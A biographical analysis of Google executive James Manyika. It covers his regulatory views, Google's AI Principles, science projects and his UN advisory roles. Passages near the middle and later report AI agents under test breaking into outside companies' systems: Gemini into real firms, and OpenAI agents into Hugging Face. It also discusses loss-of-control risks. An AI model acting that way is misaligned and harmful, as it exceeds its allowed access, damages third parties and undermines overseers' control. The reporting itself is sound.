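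He uses "well" to mean that rules should address the harms people fear and also allow the uses they want. He supports the second aim with a point made by colleagues from poorer countries on the UN advisory body he co-chaired. When Westerners there talked about misapplication and misuse, these colleagues insisted on adding "missed use", the harm done when people who could benefit from a technology never get it. His example was tuberculosis. By his figures, 30 to 40% of people with the disease in much of the world go undiagnosed for lack of staff and equipment. Google has worked on an AI screening tool in Zambia and India, and a rule that delayed such a tool by two years would also harm people, though no one could identify them.

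It's a good argument against careless rules, but it doesn't help a legislator choose between careful ones. In these interviews Manyika does not say whether governments should license the largest models, require outside audits before release, or make developers pay for damage. He told Bloomberg that industry, government and society share responsibility for oversight, but not who should decide when they disagree. On regulation he is mostly stating Google's position. The line about regulating well is not his own wording, since Pichai used it in the *Financial Times* in May 2023, in an article that called building AI responsibly the only race that matters. Manyika ended his Bloomberg interview by saying that the industry is in "a race to get it right".

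### "Bold and responsible" and its critics

The phrase "bold and responsible" first appeared in a Google blog post in January 2023, after months of talks among Manyika, Pichai, Hassabis, Dean and Marian Croak, who led the company's work on responsible AI. It soon appeared in Google's financial reports and executive interviews too. Rebecca Johnson, an AI ethics researcher at the University of Sydney who had spent time at Google as a visitor, told De Vynck that it "just sounds like a slogan". Tamara Kneese of the research group Data & Society said that Google's products, including its chatbot Bard, were already doing harm, and that big companies were asking for regulation while releasing products with little oversight. *The Washington Post* had found that several chatbots, including Bard, would recommend dangerously low-calorie diets.

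At Google's developer conference that May, Manyika conceded that there was "a natural tension" between the two words, but argued that a company can stay bold for long only if it is responsible from the start. He told De Vynck that being bold "doesn't mean hurry up". As evidence, he said Google had held back a more powerful model and launched Bard on an older one that had been trained and adjusted more. That was real restraint, and it put Google at a disadvantage while ChatGPT was taking its audience. But Google had also rushed to release Bard to the public to catch up, labelling it an experiment, while it still often made things up. Johnson's complaint is roughly that the slogan fits both decisions equally well.

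In April 2023 Manyika made a disputed claim about one of Google's models on the CBS programme *60 Minutes*. The programme reported that the model had adapted to Bengali, a language it "was not trained to know", and Manyika said on camera that after very little prompting in Bengali it could translate all of the language. Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's ethical AI team until the company fired her in 2021, pointed to Google's paper on the model, PaLM, which put Bengali at 0.026% of the training text. PaLM was trained on 780 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so about 200 million of them were Bengali.

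A Google spokesperson told BuzzFeed News that PaLM had learned to complete sentences in Bengali and other languages, but that nobody had trained it to translate between them. Both sides were right about what they were describing. Manyika had described translation without specific training, which is a notable result, and it was the presenter who made the false statement. Still, Manyika's answer left out the training data, so viewers would naturally conclude that the model had learned a language without any exposure to it.

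Google wrote the first version of its AI Principles in 2018, after employees protested against its AI work for the US military. It included a list of things Google would not build: technology likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, and anything whose purpose contravened international law and human rights. In a joint blog post on 4 February 2025, Manyika and Hassabis announced a new version, which replaced the list with promises of human oversight, due diligence and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

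They gave general reasons, writing that billions of people now used AI and that countries were competing to lead it. They thought democracies should win that competition, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security. Mitchell told Bloomberg that Google would now probably work on technology that can kill people.

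The old pledges had loopholes. The weapons pledge covered only technology whose main purpose was to injure people, and the surveillance pledge depended on what counted as an accepted norm. But an employee or a journalist could compare a contract with the list and argue that it broke a promise. It's much harder to show that oversight was not "appropriate". Manyika, who cites his childhood under Rhodesian rule when he warns about facial recognition, signed the announcement that ended the surveillance pledge. The respectable case that democracies need good military AI doesn't explain why Google also had to drop the limit on surveillance.

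In September 2026 Google confirmed that Gemini models had entered real companies' systems during tests. This is close to a textbook example of capability advancing faster than control, since the models were capable enough to get in and the test arrangements failed to keep them out. Gemini belongs to Google DeepMind, so the failure was not in Manyika's division, but people will still judge it by his rule about capability and risk. Kanchwala's report of the Bloomberg interview, published on 5 October, includes no comment from Manyika on the incident.

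### The case for benefits

Manyika's favourite evidence that AI is worth its risks comes from science, and he directs much of that work himself. In December 2024 his Quantum AI team announced a chip called Willow. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can hold a blend of 0 and 1, but heat and stray fields constantly disturb them. Engineers therefore spread one "logical" qubit over a grid of physical ones and keep checking neighbours against each other, which reveals errors without reading the stored value. A bigger grid catches more errors but also has more parts that can fail, so it lowers the overall error rate only if the parts are reliable enough.

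Google's team reported in *Nature* that Willow had crossed that line. They tested grids of 3 × 3, 5 × 5 and 7 × 7 data qubits, and each step up cut the error rate by a factor of about 2.14, to 0.143% per correction cycle on the largest. At that rate, reaching one error in a million cycles would take ten more steps, to a 27 × 27 grid. Including the extra qubits that check for errors, one logical qubit would then require 1,457 physical qubits, and Willow has 105. When Manyika described the result at Chatham House, he acknowledged how far there was still to go.

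He also told that audience that Willow had done in under five minutes a calculation that would take a leading supercomputer 10²⁵ years. This figure is better known than the result on errors but less useful, because the calculation is a benchmark with no practical use. The estimated advantage in such comparisons also shrinks when somebody finds a better method for ordinary computers, as happened after Google's similar announcement in 2019. Manyika said the result on errors was in some ways more impressive.

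Flood forecasting has helped people sooner. Most of the world's rivers have no gauge, so they lack local records on which to base a forecast. Google's researchers trained a neural network on weather data, the features of each river basin and records from thousands of rivers with gauges, then applied it to rivers without them. Grey Nearing and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that the network's forecasts of extreme floods on ungauged rivers were about as reliable five days ahead as the leading global system's estimates for the same day. Manyika said in December 2024 that the forecasts covered 700 million people in over 100 countries, and in June 2026 he told Rachel Nuwer of *Scientific American* that they covered over two billion people in more than 150 countries. Both figures are counts of people who live where Google issues forecasts, not of those who received a warning in time and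 acted on it, which would be a more important number.

Kanchwala repeats a claim that a Google system called the Planetary Prediction Engine forecast Ebola outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of Congo with 83% accuracy. Because outbreaks are rare, this figure means little without the rates of missed outbreaks and false alarms. If an outbreak occurred in 10% of the places and weeks in question, a system that always forecast "no outbreak" would be 90% accurate but would miss every outbreak.

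He also draws on work he doesn't direct, and usually credits his colleagues for it. DeepMind developed AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won Hassabis and John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. DeepMind also produced a list of 2.2 million new crystals, about 380,000 of them stable enough to be candidates for synthesis. Manyika told Nuwer that more than three million researchers in over 190 countries had used the free AlphaFold database, which is strong evidence that it is useful. The crystals are a weaker example, because two materials chemists, Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, examined a sample in 2024 and found little that was new, credible and useful.

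In 2026 he edited a second *Daedalus* volume, this one on AI and science. His *Introductory Notes* (2026) begin with the Nobel Prizes of 2024 and 2025 for work on neural networks, proteins and quantum physics. Five of the eight laureates he lists have worked at Google or DeepMind, which shows how much talent the company has gathered but also means he is not a neutral judge of the field. Manyika and Hassabis (2026) argued in *Fortune* that February that the world underrates what AI is doing for science and so leaves most of the benefit "untapped".

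Manyika told Nuwer that universities and national laboratories mostly lack the data and computing power to train large models, and that they should work with the companies that have them. Eighteen months earlier, at Chatham House, he had expected smaller and cheaper models to spread frontier research beyond a few firms. He still hopes for that, but for now he recommends partnership. This would get scientists better tools quickly, but it would also leave them dependent on a handful of companies, including Google, for access. He has said much less about what terms the scientists should ask for.

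## Government and UN advisory bodies, boards and honours

Manyika began advising governments in 2011, more than a decade before he joined Google. The public bodies he has served on could only give advice, and presidents, governors or diplomats decided whether to take it.

### Federal and state appointments

His first post was on the Commerce Department's National Innovation Advisory Board, according to the Oxford Internet Institute. In December 2012 President Barack Obama chose him as vice-chair of the Global Development Council, a non-government group that advised the White House on helping poorer countries. Mohamed El-Erian, who ran the investment firm Pimco, chaired the council. Its first report, in 2014, urged the government to rely more on private investment and to set up a development finance bank. Congress created a similar agency, the US International Development Finance Corporation,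 in 2018, but think tanks had also lobbied for one, so the council deserves at most part of the credit.

In 2016 Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker appointed Manyika to her department's new Digital Economy Board of Advisors. That December the board asked for better official statistics on the digital economy. In August 2017 white nationalists marched in Charlottesville, Virginia, and one of them drove into a crowd of counter-protesters, killing a woman. President Donald Trump then said there were "very fine people" on both sides, and Manyika and several other board members resigned within days. The department's statisticians published their first estimates of the digital economy in March 2018.

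Two years later Governor Gavin Newsom appointed him to lead California's Future of Work Commission with Mary Kay Henry, president of the Service Employees International Union. In March 2021 they published goals for 2030, including work for everyone who wants it, an end to poverty among workers and a modern benefits system. California has since set a $20 minimum wage for fast-food workers, which fits the second goal. But Henry's union had campaigned for that law, and it might well have passed without the commission.

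Congress created the National AI Advisory Committee in a January 2021 law and let the Commerce Secretary choose its members. Gina Raimondo, who then held the post, named 27 members in April 2022, with Manyika as vice-chair, three months after he started at Google. In its first annual report, in May 2023, the committee recommended wider use of the government's voluntary framework for managing AI risk, and a shared national pool of computing power and data for researchers. President Joe Biden's executive order on AI that October took up both ideas, although a separate federal task force had already designed the research pool. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Manyika's term ended that April.

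Secretary of State Antony Blinken also invited him to join the State Department's Foreign Affairs Policy Board, where he served from June 2022 to December 2024. The board advised Blinken in closed meetings, so outsiders cannot tell what Manyika recommended or whether it had any effect.

### The UN AI advisory body

UN Secretary-General António Guterres launched his High-level Advisory Body on AI on 26 October 2023 and chose Manyika and Carme Artigas as co-chairs. Artigas was then Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, and that December she led the talks on the European Union's AI Act on behalf of its member governments. Manyika was then working at Google, which would have to comply with the act.

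According to the UN, Guterres chose the 39 members, who came from 33 countries, from more than 2,000 nominations. The UN's *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* lists senior executives of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony. They served with ministers and officials from countries including the United Arab Emirates, Singapore and Brazil, academics from Moscow and Beijing, a Franciscan friar who teaches ethics, and critics of the industry such as Abeba Birhane of the Mozilla Foundation.

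The body produced an interim report in under two months and then spent about five months consulting. It held 18 "deep dives" with more than 500 experts, on subjects such as children, copyright and warfare, and received over 250 written submissions. In a survey of 348 experts from 68 countries, 71% were concerned or very concerned that harms from AI would become substantially worse within 18 months. In May 2024 the body presented its work to the United States' National AI Advisory Committee, which Manyika also helped to lead.

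The final report, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), came out on 19 September 2024. Its main complaint was about who had a say. The members looked at seven international AI agreements and initiatives from outside the UN, such as the G7's statement on AI and the declaration from the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Seven rich countries belonged to all of them, and 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, belonged to none. The members made seven recommendations:

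| Recommendation | Purpose | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Report every year on what AI can do and its risks | At work, with 40 members |
| Policy dialogue | Bring governments, companies and civil society together twice a year | First session in July 2026, next in May 2027 |
| Standards exchange | Keep a register of definitions and technical standards | Standards bodies opened a shared database in 2025 |
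| Capacity development network | Link centres that offer training, computing power and data | No network yet; Guterres promised proposals on capacity in July 2026 |
| Global fund for AI | Help poorer countries get computing power, data and models | No fund yet; the same promise applies |
| Global AI data framework | Agree principles for the use of training data | A UN working group covers data governance in general |
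| AI office | Coordinate the UN's work on AI | The UN opened a technology office with a wider remit in 2025 |

Governments have therefore acted most readily on the proposals that cost little and are not binding. The proposals to share computing power and money, which mattered most to the 118 countries, have moved slowest. At the launch of the scientific panel's first report, Guterres was still saying he would "soon" set out proposals on capacity (UN, 2026).

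It's hard to say how much credit the advisory body deserves for the panel and the dialogue. Governments committed to both in the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted on 22 September 2024, three days after the body's final report. Drafts of the compact from that spring already contained both ideas. The body's interim report, from December 2023, had called for regular scientific assessment of AI and may have influenced those drafts, but the final report came too late to do much more than add support. A week after the final report's release, Manyika joined 20 other researchers and policy specialists in signing the Manhattan Declaration, which GZERO Media's *Global researchers sign new pact to make AI a “global public good”* describes as a call for an inclusive scientific understanding of AI.

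### Where the panel and the dialogue stand

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its members in early 2026, over American objections. Oweke, who had negotiated for the developing countries, writes in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that those countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding the panel, and that richer countries opposed any such role. Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they passed a vague resolution and left the panel to write its own rules of procedure.

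The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and presented it five days later in Geneva, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Leaders from more than 160 countries took part, according to *Together for AI for Good* (Bogdan-Martin, 2026), a speech by the head of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for digital technology. Manyika's group wanted meetings twice a year, but governments have chosen a schedule closer to annual, with the next session in New York in May 2027.

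The panel's first brief was about an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), stopping the incident "is no assurance" that people can reliably keep such agents under control. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat uncertainty about one as a sign of safety.

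Guterres had invited Manyika's group to draw up plans for an international AI agency. The group turned down the idea, saying that the case for an agency with powers of inspection and enforcement "has not been made thus far" and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. But it listed developments that might justify one later, including "the prospect of uncontrollable or uncontainable AI systems being developed".

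Read literally, that condition is very easy to meet, and the Hugging Face break-in makes the prospect harder to dismiss as remote. But the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI gave no way to measure it and left any decision to governments. It also warned that waiting for a threat to emerge might mean responding too late. In hindsight, the members would have done better to attach a date or a formal review to their conditions.

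### The AI for Good Global Commission

Manyika returned to UN work in July 2026 as a founding member of the AI for Good Global Commission, which the UN and the ITU convened. According to Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026), its co-chairs are Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff and President Paul Kagame of Rwanda. The commission aims to spread AI infrastructure and skills, especially in developing countries, and to secure joint commitments from companies and governments on global problems. It first met in Geneva on 8 July.

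Unlike the advisory body, the commission is meant to get AI into use. Companies have the money and equipment to do that, so it makes sense for them to be well represented. The members include the heads of Amazon and Nvidia, the president of Microsoft and a co-founder of Anthropic. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, described the commission as "full of Big Tech executives". The danger is that governments will start to treat it as a source of advice on regulation as well. As of late 2026, it is too new to have results to judge.

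### Should a Google executive have co-chaired the UN body?

Google could gain or lose from the advice that Manyika helped write in 2024. An international agency with inspection powers could have delayed Google's models. A global fund for computing power might buy some of it from Google. A co-chair also has more influence than an ordinary member over what a group discusses and how it settles disagreements.

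The advisory body's main safeguard was that members served "in their personal capacity". Manyika therefore spoke for himself, and Google did not have to accept the result, but the safeguard did not address his Google salary. The published terms of reference contain no duty to declare financial interests and no rule on when a member should stay out of a discussion. The final report represented a "majority consensus" but does not record who disagreed with what. The National AI Advisory Committee was more open in one respect, because US law requires such committees to hold most meetings in public. The law also requires them to balance their members' points of view.

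The EU has stricter rules for the scientific panel that helps enforce its AI Act. The regulation reproduced in SpringLex's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025) excludes anyone who works for an AI provider, so Manyika could not have joined. It also requires members to declare their interests. The comparison is a little unfair, since the EU's experts can send regulators formal alerts about particular models, while the UN body wrote general advice. Still, the UN could easily have required its members to declare their interests.

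Most of the published criticism concerns the scientific panel that followed. By Oweke's count, four of the panel's 40 experts work mainly for big American technology companies, although governments broadly agreed that they wanted to protect the panel from the industry. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, objected that the report included no declarations of members' interests. They wanted a standing committee on conflicts of interest, with rules on when members must step aside, but added that the gap "is not evidence of capture". Virginia Dignum had served on Manyika's advisory body, which also lacked these protections.

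Governments and donors can also create conflicts of interest. When the General Assembly appointed the panel, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert whom Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Ahmed (2026) wrote in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to people who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Manyika's advisory body looks better in this respect because no AI company was among its donors, which were 11 governments, the EU, an organisation of French-speaking countries and the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic fund of eBay's founder.

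There is a good case for including industry in the advisory body. A handful of companies know far more than anyone else about the strongest models, an imbalance the body itself wanted to reduce. Advice from people who have never built such systems may be impossible to carry out. Executives from rival companies can also check one another's claims, at least where their interests differ.

But a body can learn from companies without letting them write its conclusions. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that the scientific panel consist of experts with no direct ties to industry or government, and that companies have a separate advisory role. The same split in the earlier body would have kept most of the technical knowledge and spared Manyika the suspicion. As a smaller change, Guterres could have kept executives as members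 and chosen the chairs from elsewhere. Neither co-chair of the new panel, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, works for an AI company.

No published evidence shows that Manyika's job at Google changed any recommendation. The decision against an agency suited companies that dislike inspection, but governments' reluctance is enough to explain it, and OpenAI's leaders had themselves called for an international inspection agency in 2023. The final report also contains passages that a lobbyist for Google would have cut. It states that compliance often rests on "voluntarism" and that the concentration of decisions in the technology sector "cannot be justified".

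That doesn't settle the matter, because influence may also work by keeping some options from being pursued. A criticism published in Tech Policy Press is that the UN's plans for spreading AI depend on private investment, and so risk making poorer countries more reliant on the same few companies. The 2024 proposal for a fund that would accept computing power and models from companies is open to that objection. But representatives of poorer countries had their own reasons to want such a fund, and they would probably have asked for it whoever was chair.

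### Boards, fellowships and honours

Biographies of Manyika often repeat old text. Lever for Change, a charity that matches donors with projects, still listed him on the boards of the Hewlett and MacArthur foundations in December 2024, though he has since left both. The Markle Foundation had already described those roles in the past tense in July 2024, but it did the same for his seat on Airbnb's board, which he had joined only ten months earlier. The Broad Institute, a biomedical research centre, still listed him as a board member in August 2026, on a page with a 2022 biography. The most recent official biography, the AI for Good Global Commission's *Commissioner — James Manyika*, confirms three of the fellowships.

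In the table, "probably" means that older sources list him and nothing indicates that he has left.

| Position or honour | Dates | Current in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Airbnb, director | From September 2023 | Probably |
| Broad Institute, board member | By 2021 | Yes, as of August |
| Lever for Change, board member | By 2024 | Probably |
| MacArthur Foundation, board member | By 2022 | No |
| Hewlett Foundation, board member | By 2022 | No |
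| AI2050, co-chair | From 2022 | Probably |
| American Academy of Arts and Sciences, fellow | By 2021 | Yes |
| Stanford's AI institute, distinguished fellow | By 2022 | Yes |
| Oxford, distinguished fellow in ethics in AI | By 2022 | Yes |
| Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, visiting professor | From 2021 | Probably |
| TIME 100 AI list | 2023 | Single award |
| *New African* list of the 100 most influential Africans | 2020, 2022, 2025 | Separate awards |

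AI2050 has the closest connection to his other work. It funds academics to work on making AI beneficial and reducing its risks, with $125 million over its first five years from the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Manyika co-chairs it with Schmidt and is unpaid for his advisory work there.
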